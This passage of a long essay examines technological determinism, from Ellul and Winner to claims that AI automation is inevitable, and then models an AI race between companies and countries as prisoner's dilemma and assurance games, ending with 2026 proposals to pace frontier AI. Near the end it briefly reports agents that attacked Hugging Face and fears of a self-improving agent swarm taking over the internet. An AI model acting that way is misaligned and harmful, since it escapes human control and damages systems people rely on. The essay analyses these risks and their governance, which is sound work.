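Some of Ellul's admirers say that he exaggerated on purpose. John Wilkinson, who translated the book, thought he was reducing everything to absurdity to make the pattern clear. Katherine Temple, another interpreter, thought he was showing where present trends would lead if nobody checked them. This would excuse the remarks about jazz, but if the book is a caricature, it isn't evidence that people have already lost control. The New Atlantis, which is sympathetic to Ellul, admits that it is often hard to tell whether he is exaggerating or reporting what he believes to be fact, and says this may be the book's worst weakness.

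His religious writings give a better defence. Ellul was a Protestant lay theologian as well as a sociologist, and he meant his books on freedom and hope to answer his books on technique. He complained that nobody read them together. In later essays he called for an "ethics of nonpower", in which people agree to do less than they are able to do. Someone who recommends this must think that people can refuse a technique, even if they almost never do. So Ellul is mainly claiming that people *won't* refuse techniques, which is a much less final claim than the language of his last chapter suggests.

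His argument is most convincing as a description of a bias. In many modern organisations, someone can propose a more efficient method without giving any further reason, but anyone who opposes it must give one, preferably with figures. A few refusals wouldn't refute that, and a small bias can have large effects over time. Suppose the city council rejects one technical proposal in ten and never revisits a decision. After fifty proposals, it has forty-five new techniques. It was free to refuse any of them, and perhaps nobody on the council wanted all forty-five.

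### Winner: nobody is steering, and technology isn't either

Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, kept Ellul's observation that nobody is in charge but dropped the idea that technique has purposes of its own. He was a student at Berkeley in the 1960s, when a speaker urged protesters to throw their bodies on the gears of the university "machine". In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) traces his interest in the subject to that speech, but he also recalls that people can be fond of an institution they are fighting. He wanted to know how such institutions escape the control of the people in them.

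Like Piel, Winner noticed how much the meaning of "technology" had broadened. An American dictionary of 1909 defined it as the science of the industrial arts, while the 1961 edition included all the means by which a people provides itself with material goods. The critic Evgeny Morozov later concluded that people should stop talking about technology in general and look at particular technologies. Winner still discussed technology in general, but he replaced Ellul's single force with several processes that can be studied separately.

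One is drift, in which people introduce technologies for narrow reasons and the technologies then affect each other in ways nobody planned. For example, the police put up cameras to catch car thieves. Insurers start charging more on streets without cameras, shops leave those streets, and after ten years the city is laid out differently. Nobody chose this outcome, but it came about without the technology having a will of its own.

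Another is the technological imperative, by which Winner means that a device works only if people supply a chain of other things. A camera needs power, storage, repair crews, rules about who may watch the footage, and lawyers to handle disputes over those rules. The necessity is practical, since a city must provide all this if it wants working cameras, but it could also decide that it doesn't want them. Giving them up gets harder as more people earn their living from the chain.

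Winner uses the term "reverse adaptation" for people changing their ends to suit the means they have. Suppose the police buy cameras to make a city safer. Cameras are good at recording street offences and useless against fraud, so the police gradually pay more attention to street offences and measure their success by them. Eventually "safety" means whatever cameras can improve. Winner lists several ways large organisations do this: they control their markets, influence the politicians who are supposed to regulate them, look for missions that suit their equipment, promote the needs they serve, and find or invent crises that justify expansion. His theory is easier to check than Ellul's because people with salaries and budgets do all of these things, and a journalist or a parliamentary committee could look for them.

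Winner compares the way people generally adopt technology to sleepwalking. They change how they live, but they treat the decision as a purchase and don't ask what else they are agreeing to. Early in the book, he says people took the disruptions as inevitable "simply because no one bothered to ask" whether there were other possibilities.

He therefore treats talk of machines with a life of their own as a symptom of the problem. In his last chapter he returns to Frankenstein, as Ong had done, but draws a different lesson. In Mary Shelley's novel, Victor Frankenstein runs away from his creature on the night he brings it to life. He makes no provision for it and doesn't think about its place in the world until it has begun to kill. In Winner's reading, the creature is dangerous largely because its maker abandoned it. Likewise, a technology with no will of its own can be out of control because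 the people responsible for it have stopped paying attention.

### What people could do about it

Winner's main proposal is to treat technologies as a kind of legislation. A new road system or computer network governs how people live for decades, much as a law does, so the people it affects should have a say in its design. He also suggests that, in general, technologies should be understandable to non-experts and easy to change, and that people should be wary of any that make them heavily dependent.

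He also recommends a peaceful version of Luddism, named after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. People would disconnect a system for a while, or leave it unrepaired when it breaks, to find out how it had been affecting them. The imaginary city could switch off the cameras in half its districts for a year. Residents would learn whether burglary rose, and probably also which insurers, shops and officials had come to rely on the cameras without anyone noticing. The method is less useful for a water supply or a hospital, where the experiment might kill people. It also needs the cooperation of those who run the system, who may have the most to lose from the result.

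Reverse adaptation is the hardest problem for this programme, because sleepwalkers who wake up may find that they like where they are. If the police now define safety as fewer street offences, the cameras succeed and everybody reaches their goals. The city could then have excellent control on Chin and colleagues' definition. But that definition also includes the ability to reset goals, and somebody has to judge whether the residents changed their own minds or the equipment did. It would help if the council wrote down what it wanted from the cameras before buying them. Ten years later, residents could compare that list with what the police then count as success, and decide whether they would have chosen the change if asked.

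## A fixed order of discovery: is there only one path for technology?

Winner thought that people could choose their technologies if they paid attention. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that paying attention would make little difference. They think physics and economic incentives have already fixed the course of civilisation, so people will end up with "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone decides.

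Barnett and his two colleagues founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the entire economy. Some people hope that AI developers will build tools to help workers rather than agents to replace them. Barnett and his colleagues call this a false choice. They argue that someone will build the agents anyway, so the only real decision is whether to speed things up. They have a commercial interest in the automation they call inevitable, and they end their essay by inviting software engineers to join them. This is a reason to check their evidence carefully, but it doesn't make them wrong.

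### From lenses to the automation of every job

The argument starts from the fact that inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody could build a telescope before people knew how to grind lenses, or light a house with electricity before anyone could generate it. Barnett and colleagues call this network of dependencies the tech tree and say that people discover it rather than design it.

The fact that some inventions require others doesn't by itself fix the order of discovery. People could make six unrelated inventions in 720 different orders. If the six form three pairs, and the second invention in each pair requires the first, 90 orders are still possible. In *Technocalvinism*, the AI entrepreneur Drago gives an example from computer security, where tools for defence needn't come after tools for attack: "You do not require bigger arrows to build bigger shields."

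The tree alone is not enough for their argument, so Barnett and colleagues add that inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible, often in several places at once, and that isolated societies arrive at the same technologies. They infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution. They accept that people can give up a technology that has good substitutes, such as nuclear power, or one that pays off slowly, such as human cloning. But they think nobody can forgo a technology that gives its users a quick and overwhelming advantage, and they expect full automation to be one. A better vacuum cleaner still needs a person in the room to use it, whereas a factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms.

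Much of this argument is older than the AI industry. In *Convergence*, Kelly (2010) argues that if history were replayed, very similar inventions would appear in a very similar order. He quotes two people who collected examples of parallel invention and asked whether the electric railway wasn't inevitable once the world had railways and electric motors.

### What multiple discovery shows

In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone and Elisha Gray's lawyer notified the patent office of an almost identical design. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had collected about 150 such cases by 1922. Robert K. Merton, the sociologist who wrote the foreword to Ellul's book, had 261 by 1961. According to a Brian Potter essay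 quoted in (Roughly) Daily (2025), Merton also noticed that people had been independently arriving at the idea of multiple discovery since the early nineteenth century.

Merton thought that most discoveries were multiples, meaning that more than one person made them independently. As the historian John Hedley Brooke explains, Merton believed that discoveries with a single author would have been multiples too, if the other scientists hadn't stopped once one of them published. Scientists worry about priority because they expect a rival to make the same discovery. Lemley reaches a similar view in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, from surveys of hundreds of important technologies. Two or more teams invented almost all of them at about the same time, and the exceptions often began with an accident or an experimental error.

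Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, showed in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that a list like Merton's could also come from luck. He imagined a thousand blindfolded men reaching up at random into a tree with a thousand apples. Some apples attract several hands, some attract one, and some attract none. If each apple attracts *μ* hands on average, the chance that exactly *k* hands reach it is

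*P*(*k*) = e^(−*μ*) *μ*^*k* / *k*!

This is the Poisson distribution. When *μ* is 1, about 37% of the apples stay on the tree, 37% attract one hand, and 26% attract more than one. For a thousand possible discoveries, the model predicts 184 pairs, 61 triples and 15 quadruples. Merton's list had 179, 51 and 17.

There can therefore be hundreds of multiples even if more than a third of possible discoveries aren't made in the period. Merton couldn't have listed the missing discoveries, because nobody had made them. The table shows what the model implies for different averages.

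| Average times people make each possible discovery | Multiples as a share of actual discoveries | Possible discoveries nobody makes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 3% | 94% |
| 1 | 42% | 37% |
| 3 | 84% | 5% |
| 5 | 97% | 0.7% |

A determinist can use multiples alone to show that nearly every discovery was bound to happen only if multiples outnumber single discoveries by more than five to one, as in the third row.

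Determinists can reply that the average depends on how long people keep looking. If it is 1 over twenty years and the search continues at the same rate, it is 5 over a century, and fewer than one in a hundred possible discoveries is missed. Merton's point about rivals who stop work also means that historical records understate how many people would have succeeded. These are good replies, but they support the claim that someone will make a discovery eventually, not that it will come in a fixed order or at a particular time. The timing matters because the same machine might enter a very different world in 1980 than in 1900.

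### Big ideas have backups

Price's model treats every discovery as equally easy to make. It predicts that Merton's list would have about one discovery made by at least six people, but the list has eight. This suggests that some discoveries are easier than others and attract more people.

Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that count ordinary discoveries as well as famous ones. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists and mathematicians, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, roughly 2.5% of projects would end that way. Structural biologists deposit almost all their finished protein models in one database, and a study of it found separate teams working on the same or closely related structures in 2.9% of cases. For US patents, the rate of simultaneous invention may be only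 0.02%.

These figures are close to the first row of the table or below it, but they describe typical discoveries, while Lemley's surveys cover inventions that turned out to matter. Clancy finds that important work attracts more rivals. The most popular group of proteins in the database had almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. He estimates that if there is a 2–3% chance each year that someone else will have an idea and publish it, the chance that nobody does so within twenty years is 54–67%. At 10% a year, which he thinks possible for an important idea, it is 12%. He concludes that the core of human knowledge is robust to the loss of individual discoverers, but its more specialized parts aren't. The most vulnerable ideas are those whose importance nobody can see in advance.

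This distinction makes the Mechanize prediction more plausible for AI now than it would have been ten years ago. Drago points out that OpenAI started as a non-profit with donors who expected no return, and that most people inside the company didn't expect ChatGPT to succeed. At that stage, a few people's decisions may have mattered a great deal. Today many companies are trying to automate work, so if a workable method exists and one company misses it, another will probably find it.

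Wars provide a crude test of what happens when researchers can't copy each other. During the First World War, the share of citations to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the topics that scientists on the two sides worked on drifted further apart each year. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole subjects that Americans barely touched. After being stuck on one problem for twenty years, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague for help and learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. But Clancy notes that it is far from clear whether the end of this isolation dramatically changed the quality of mathematics as a whole, which fits his view that the details diverge more than the main ideas.

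Discovery doesn't always follow quickly once the ingredients exist, either. The ingredients of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, were available for decades before Charles Townes combined them, according to another of Potter's essays in (Roughly) Daily. The delay was much shorter for GPT-4. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train it became available in about 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. Two examples can't establish how long the delay typically is.

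### Did isolated societies converge?

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he met a society that had developed separately from his own for over 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues list what the Aztecs and the Spanish still had in common, including irrigated fields, street grids, currency, tax officials and standing armies. Farming is probably the best example. According to Vice's *What It Means That Humans Invented Farming Twice*, researchers take its separate origins as a sign that it was more or less inevitable once the Ice Age ended and the climate suited it.

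The wheel, which Barnett and colleagues also count as a repeated invention, is a worse example. Drago points out that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but didn't build carts, even though the Maya had paved roads, one of them over sixty miles long. Some historians blame the lack of suitable animals. Drago answers that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas. His point about llamas is weaker, since they lived in the Andes, far from the wheeled toys. But the toys show that people can have an invention for centuries without using it in the way that now seems obvious.

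People can also lose technologies. Greek craftsmen built a geared machine for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and machines of similar complexity didn't reappear until at least the fourteenth century AD. Roman concrete disappeared for nearly two thousand years. Drago accepts that someone might extend the time allowed until every technology has appeared somewhere, but he thinks this makes the theory impossible to refute. It also confuses invention with diffusion, because a technology that spread from one place to everywhere else needed only one inventor.

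Matthijs Maas, writing as criticalmaas in *No True Scotland*, argues that nobody has found a fair way to separate truly technological societies from the rest, which a determinist would need to do to dismiss such cases. It is circular to define a civilisation as a society with stone monuments, roads and an army, and then conclude that all civilisations converged on them. Cahokia, in North America, was a complex and hierarchical society without writing. The surviving evidence is also biased towards things that don't burn. In the second century, the Kushan built wooden towers at least 400 feet tall in what is now Peshawar, but lightning eventually destroyed them completely.

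Maas also considers the view that premodern societies matter only if they were on the way to an industrial revolution. He replies that historians disagree about what caused the Industrial Revolution. If the cause was cheap coal, most earlier technologies made little difference, but if it was a package of manufacturing skills, many earlier technologies may have been essential. He wants to admit premodern cases as evidence without deciding in advance how much weight they deserve.

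These cases deserve some weight because they show that large societies could work well without things that now seem indispensable. They are weaker evidence about what happens when such a society meets a better-armed one. The Aztec capital fell two years after Cortés arrived, although smallpox and his local allies contributed greatly to its fall.

### Does the route matter if the destination is fixed?

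Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, accepts a good deal of technological determinism but observes that plenty of water is still above the ocean, in lakes and glaciers. Even when an outcome is inevitable, how it comes about can matter enormously. Keller thinks Britain was bound to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while independence in India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Someone who speeds up an inevitable change still leaves everyone else less time to prepare, and is responsible for doing so.

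Small events may also change where technology ends up. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and didn't report an attack. If he had, a nuclear war might have followed. Some critics of Mechanize conclude that the future can't already be fixed if it depends so heavily on one person's judgement.

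Petrov is a good counterexample to the claim that the course of civilisation is fixed, but a weaker one to the claim that technologies come in a fixed order, because survivors of a nuclear war might eventually have rebuilt the same machines. Small changes usually have little long-term effect, but at certain points they can lead to very different outcomes. People who disagree about whether AI is inevitable may be disagreeing about how close it is to such a point, and counting multiple discoveries doesn't help settle that.

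The comparison with a stream also treats people's ability to coordinate as constant. States and companies are often bad at acting together, but they could get better at it through new institutions, better forecasting and perhaps AI itself. A civilisation that could agree on goals could choose which technologies to develop and in what order. Coordination might not improve, or might improve too slowly to matter, but past failures don't prove that it can't improve.

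Drago argues that people have already changed the order in which technologies arrive by speeding up safer or more useful ones relative to more harmful ones, which he calls differential technological development. Governments and investors supported renewable energy while it was still too expensive to compete, and it now competes on cost with fossil fuels. Barnett and colleagues might answer that cheap solar panels would have come eventually. But if the aim is to limit climate change, most of the benefit comes from having them decades sooner.

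Drago thinks the order in which different kinds of AI are developed could determine where the technology ends up. Workers are a large market for AI that makes them more productive, but only while they have incomes. If full automation comes first, that market may shrink before anyone has developed good products for it. Drago has a commercial interest in this argument, since his company, Workshop Labs, builds AI that acts for individual users. He admits he can't guarantee that such systems will keep up with full automation.

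His best criticism is about the exception for technologies that offer an overwhelming advantage. If people restrain a technology, Barnett and colleagues can say that its advantage wasn't large enough, and if people fail to restrain it, that the advantage must have been overwhelming. Ellul's critics found the same problem in his theory. The claim would be a real prediction if someone measured the advantage, and said how large it had to be, before seeing whether people gave the technology up.

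Clancy reviews the evidence on both sides in *Are Technologies Inevitable?* He begins with the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who also imagined replaying the tape of history, but expected life to evolve radically differently each time. Clancy supports Gould's view by noting that inventors combine existing parts, so there is a huge number of possible technologies, which people seem to have explored haphazardly. Technologies that get an early lead, sometimes by accident, then tend to keep it. He also gives reasons to doubt Gould's view: the useful combinations may be few, different routes may lead to the same laws of nature, and inventors can look ahead, which evolution can't.

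Clancy concludes that people can probably have a big influence on the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but that the major paradigms tend to appear eventually. Similarly, according to a passage on The Living Library, the microphone and the laser were inevitable in roughly the period they appeared, but their designs varied with the inventor, the culture and the source of money.

So it matters whether the choice between AI that assists workers and AI that replaces them is a choice of paradigm or of detail. Mechanize treats replacement as part of the paradigm. That seems plausible for a task such as moving boxes, where the customer cares only about the result. It is less obvious for the work of a doctor or teacher, where people may disagree about what the result should be.

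### The bicycle and the missile

Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker built an approach called the social construction of technology around this disagreement about results. Its central claim is that a machine doesn't succeed simply because it works, since different groups have different ideas of what working means. Their main example, in a 1984 article, was the early bicycle, which Feenberg later used as well.

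The standard bicycle of the 1870s had a huge front wheel with the pedals fixed to it. A bigger wheel meant more speed, and the rider sat high above the road. Pinch and Bijker asked which groups cared about this machine and what problems each had with it. Athletic young men enjoyed showing off their nerve. Older men were afraid of falling, and women also had to cope with long skirts and public disapproval. Pinch and Bijker treated the bicycle as, in effect, two machines, the Macho Machine and the Unsafe Machine, and improving one didn't necessarily improve the other.

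The air-filled tyre shows how the argument ended. Its supporters first offered it as a way to reduce vibration, but sporting cyclists didn't mind vibration and thought the tyre looked ridiculous. Then riders using it began to win races, and cyclists came to see it as a way to go faster. By the late 1890s, most groups had accepted a low bicycle with equal wheels, air tyres and a chain to the back wheel. Pinch and Bijker call this settlement closure. It took nearly twenty years to reach, but in hindsight the modern bicycle looked like the design that engineers had been heading for all along.

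Many technological designs have lost such contests. Shorting Civilization's *Electrification, Refrigerators, and the Social Construction of Technology* (2016) mentions the gas refrigerator, which lost to the electric one. The Convivial Society's *Resistance Is Futile* quotes the historian Thomas Misa, who says people see only the results of past choices and mistakenly assume there was no other path.

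The history of the bicycle still gives determinism some support. Once the low model had air tyres, it was both safer and faster, and cyclists all over the world now ride something like it. Pinch and Bijker show that people had to decide what counted as a better bicycle, but not that they could easily have ended up with a worse one.

Donald MacKenzie chose a harder case in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of nuclear missile guidance. Two superpowers were competing for survival, and accuracy looks like something every army must want more of. Engineers measure it by the radius within which half the warheads land. Halving that radius makes little difference against a city, but against a hardened missile silo it is worth as much as making the bomb eight times more powerful, by a standard rule of thumb.

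MacKenzie traced the development of missile guidance systems through documents and interviews. He found that demand for accuracy depended on what people wanted the missiles to do. The US Navy built its early submarine missiles mainly to threaten cities, while parts of the Air Force wanted to hit Soviet silos. Charles Stark Draper's laboratory at MIT promoted ever more precise gyroscopes and found allies who would pay for them. Airlines used related instruments but cared more about cost and reliability, and had little reason to pay for more accuracy once the instruments could guide a plane across an ocean. MacKenzie concluded that accuracy kept growing because enough people with money and influence worked for it, not because the technology naturally developed in that direction.

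He also thought trends like this are partly self-fulfilling, because engineers expect them to continue and set their targets accordingly. *Progression of the Inevitable*, an online essay, presents Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, as evidence that technology follows paths people can't change. But chip makers also used Moore's law to plan their products, so its steadiness is partly due to their planning. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) suggests that something similar happens with AI. It traces disagreements about whether AI will transform society largely to different views of history, and points out that people who expect this transformation have a stronger reason to race to be first.

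In "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty" (1993), Winner objected that practitioners of the new approach study the groups who shape a technology and neglect people who have no voice in it. Pinch and Bijker did include women, who mostly couldn't ride the high bicycle, but their method works best for groups that were able to make their complaints heard. People in cities within range of the missiles MacKenzie studied had a strong interest in missile design but had no part in it. Winner also complained that these researchers explain where technologies come from but pay little attention to how they affect people's lives.

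His objection matters for the question of control because the people who chose a design may have been a few engineers and generals. Showing that they chose it refutes the idea that the design was inevitable, but everyone else could have had no more control than if it had been.

### Invention, deployment and loss of control

When someone calls AI inevitable, they may mean that somebody will invent it, that everyone will end up using it, or that people will lose control of it. These are different predictions, and all three together are less likely than the first alone. Someone who is 90% sure that AI will be invented, 90% sure that universal use would follow, and 90% sure that loss of control would follow from that should be only about 73% sure that all three will happen.

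Multiple discovery is evidence about invention, so it supports fairly well the prediction that somebody will build AI capable of replacing most workers, provided that such AI is possible and companies keep looking for it. It gives almost no support to the other two predictions.

The Mesoamerican wheel shows that invention doesn't guarantee wide use, and so do Google's computerised glasses. After trying them, Phil Libin, then chief executive of the software company Evernote, made a "firm prediction" that in as little as three years he would never look at the world without something like them. The Convivial Society notes that the prediction hasn't aged well. Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay or regulate the use of a technology. To argue that AI will be used everywhere, they rely on a separate claim that countries without it will fall behind. People who run schools,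 clinics and workplaces also make many of the decisions about whether to use a technology, and MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* warns that they may give up that role if they believe resistance is pointless.

Wide use of a technology doesn't show who loses control either. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, but a script with thousands of characters made it less useful to them than in Europe. Barnett and colleagues cite the European press as a technology that escaped control, because Catholic monarchs tried to limit it by licensing and censorship but couldn't stop the growth of Protestantism. The monarchs did lose control of what their subjects read, but Protestant preachers could reach readers in towns they had never visited.

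## Competition that punishes restraint

Barnett and colleagues' argument that countries without AI will fall behind relies on competition, which can push everyone the same way even if technology has no direction of its own. The political scientist Allan Dafoe developed a general version of this argument in a 2015 article. He noticed that scholars mostly use "technological determinism" to dismiss theories they dislike, and he thought the idea deserved more serious treatment.

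Dafoe treats determinism as a family of claims that stress technology's autonomy, its social effects or both. He argues that determinists and their critics can both be right, because they often work at different scales. Pinch and Bijker followed a few groups of cyclists over about twenty years, and at that scale it is easy to see people making choices. Someone who compares many societies over several centuries sees more constraint, partly because some of the societies that chose differently no longer exist.

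He calls his mechanism military-economic adaptationism. Among a hundred small states that raise their armies in different ways, one might start to collect taxes in money and drill a permanent army, perhaps for reasons unrelated to war. Its army would win more battles than its neighbours' armies, and its taxes could pay for the next war. The neighbours would have to copy it or lose territory. Eventually no state would rely on farmers who go home for the harvest, and a ruler who went back to that system would risk his country.

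Suppose one state in a hundred has a permanent army, and the ratio of states with such armies to states without them grows by half in each generation. After five generations, about 7 states in a hundred have one, rising to 37 after ten and 97 after twenty. A historian of any one state would find ministers arguing about money and a decision that could have gone either way, but the overall result would hardly depend on any single state's decision.

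Every ruler in this example may have excellent control of his own army, by Chin and colleagues' definition. But the system of states isn't under control, because none of the rulers aimed at a world full of permanent armies and none could have prevented it by refusing to have one.

Something similar happened to Japan after American warships arrived in Edo Bay in 1853. Within twenty years, its government had introduced conscription and opened a railway. Japanese leaders argued about how to respond, but leaving the country as it was had become very dangerous.

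### What competition leaves open

Competition narrows only the choices that affect strength. Two countries with equally good armies can still have very different schools. The pressure is also weaker on countries that are far from any rival. Dafoe presents his mechanism as a special case of a broader theory, sociotechnical selectionism, in which things besides war and trade also decide which technologies survive. Cyclists' tastes, for example, selected among bicycles, so the theory accommodates Pinch and Bijker's account too.

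The breadth of that theory is also a weakness. If "fit" means only "survived", selection can explain any outcome afterwards but cannot predict it. Barnett and colleagues' exception for overwhelming advantages had the same problem. Samuel Bagg, a political scientist, thinks it quite likely that some version of the Darwinian view of society and culture is true, but says social scientists would not have to change their methods much if it were. For example, they would still have to find out why a particular army won.

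People can also change what competition rewards, as Parliament did when it limited child labour. Countries have no parliament above them, so they would need an agreement that each had reason to keep.

### An AI race in numbers

Suppose companies A and B are close to building an AI that can improve itself. Each can hold back until it has better safeguards, or race. The table shows A's payoffs in two versions of the game, and B's payoffs mirror them. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

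| What A does | What B does | A's payoff, first game | A's payoff, second game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Holds back | 4 | 2 |
| Races | Races | 1 | 1 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | 0 |

In the first game, if B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So whatever B does, A does better by racing, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 1, although both would have got 3 if they had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when nobody is reckless or badly informed. The directors of both companies may wish that both had held back.

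The second game is the same except that racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4, perhaps because the directors think a company that rushes ahead has a fair chance of losing control of its own system. A now does best by copying B. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither company gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each player will hold back only if it is sure enough that the other will too.

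If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, A gets 3*p* on average by holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p* by racing. Holding back is better if *p* is above 50%. If racing alone were worth 2.5 instead of 2, A would need to be more than 67% sure that B would hold back.

Which game the companies are in therefore depends largely on how dangerous they think the technology is, because a company that fears its own AI gains less by having it first. The companies may also disagree. If A's directors see the second game and B's see the first, B will race, and A will too if it expects B to, so one confident company can be enough to start a race among cautious ones.

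### What inspectors and fines would change

In the assurance game, inspectors alone may be enough to prevent a race. If they can show A that B is holding back, *p* rises and A has no reason to race. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, inspectors alone don't help, because A would race even if it knew that B was holding back.

That game needs penalties to make both companies hold back. If inspectors catch a racing company with probability *d* and the fine is *F*, the average fine for racing is *dF*. Racing gives a company an advantage of 1 whatever the other company does, so both will hold back if *dF* is more than 1. A fine of 2 is enough if inspectors catch more than half of the companies that race, and a fine of 5 is enough if they catch more than a fifth.

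Companies can also punish each other for racing if the game continues. Suppose B will hold back until it sees A race, and then race in every later round. If A races in the first round, it gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in every later one. A therefore does better on average by holding back if the chance of another round is always above one in three. But this deterrent disappears if the first round decides everything, and some people fear that self-improving AI will turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one.

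### Which game are the AI companies playing?

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of companies that build the most advanced AI signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for controlling the pace. This fits both games, since holding back alone is the worst outcome in each.

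In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own next generation. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet. He thought that slowing down a few years earlier would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weaker models of the time, but that even an extra year or two would now be valuable.

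His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same sort of access as employees. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI were among those who backed Amodei. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also endorse a general slowdown. Its payoff is 4 if it races while its rivals hold back and only 1 if they race as well, so it has a reason to recommend restraint to them.

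A company that gives something up before its rivals do provides better evidence. Anthropic later postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to Amodei's plan, reports that he called this "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that saw only a prisoner's dilemma wouldn't have delayed. But Anthropic gave up less than six weeks of progress, because smaller-scale research continued and would make up part of the delay, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) explains.

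Investors didn't punish Anthropic, either. Its shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the Chinese version of the article. This is weak evidence that investors reward restraint, because on the same day a broker began recommending the shares and they joined a stock index.

Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, Freedom Bunker reports. Amodei's plan doesn't require companies to stop making progress, and a finished model is poor evidence of how fast its maker is training the next one, so it would be unfair to call the releases cheating. But they show that the companies need a definition of holding back before anyone can check whether they are doing it.

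### From promises to law

By the end of November, Amodei was asking for penalties as well as inspectors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI may improve itself. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company couldn't use a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. Amodei would rather limit models by their capabilities than by computing power, but he leaves the numbers to a qualified agency.

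He thinks the rules must be compulsory because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public. The confident company in the model poses the same problem, which promises from the other companies don't solve. Representative Greg Casar wants to go further. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

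Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours. They proposed limits on how much more intelligent than people an AI may be, and companies could raise these limits as they proved their safeguards. UA.News points out that they left open what part governments would play and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Their scheme might work in an assurance game, where companies mainly need to know what the others are doing, but it would need penalties in a prisoner's dilemma.

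In any case, the law may not allow the companies to agree to slow down. UA.News reports that a joint slowdown might count as illegal collusion and that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether one would be lawful. Competition law is designed to keep companies in something like a prisoner's dilemma, because customers usually benefit when companies can't agree to produce less. An agreement to build dangerous AI more slowly might justify an exception, but the companies have no authority to make one.

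Some people suspect them of wanting the exception for other reasons. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, thinks a slowdown suits AI companies because each new model costs so much more than the last. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would have power over it. His worry is reasonable for any scheme with penalties, since somebody has to impose them.

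Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, doesn't think the AI industry needs to slow down. Nvidia sells the chips that the industry trains its models on, and it may gain more from a race between AI companies than from mutual restraint. Neither game describes a player with those preferences, and better information about its rivals wouldn't make it want a slowdown.

### The race between countries

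President Trump may have similar preferences. After the calls for a slower pace, he wrote a post, quoted by the journalist Mohamed Chebaro, about a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. An editorial in China's state-backed *Global Times* called the warnings about AI a "Cold War playbook" aimed at Beijing. Chebaro concludes that a binding international agreement is far-fetched, because each country would treat the other's slowdown as a chance to catch up.

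The governments' actions have been less one-sided. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents and hold further talks. Amodei welcomed both steps, and notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with AI companies, encourages measures similar to embedded evaluators. Trump has therefore accepted some inspection while rejecting measures to slow AI development. The hotline may build trust, but neither country can use it to check how fast the other is training new models.

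Amodei himself wouldn't stop. When Russell described his two transitions, he said Amodei wanted to stop if everyone else did. But in November Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, in his view, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He seems to think that if the United States held back and China didn't, the result would be close to the zero in the table.

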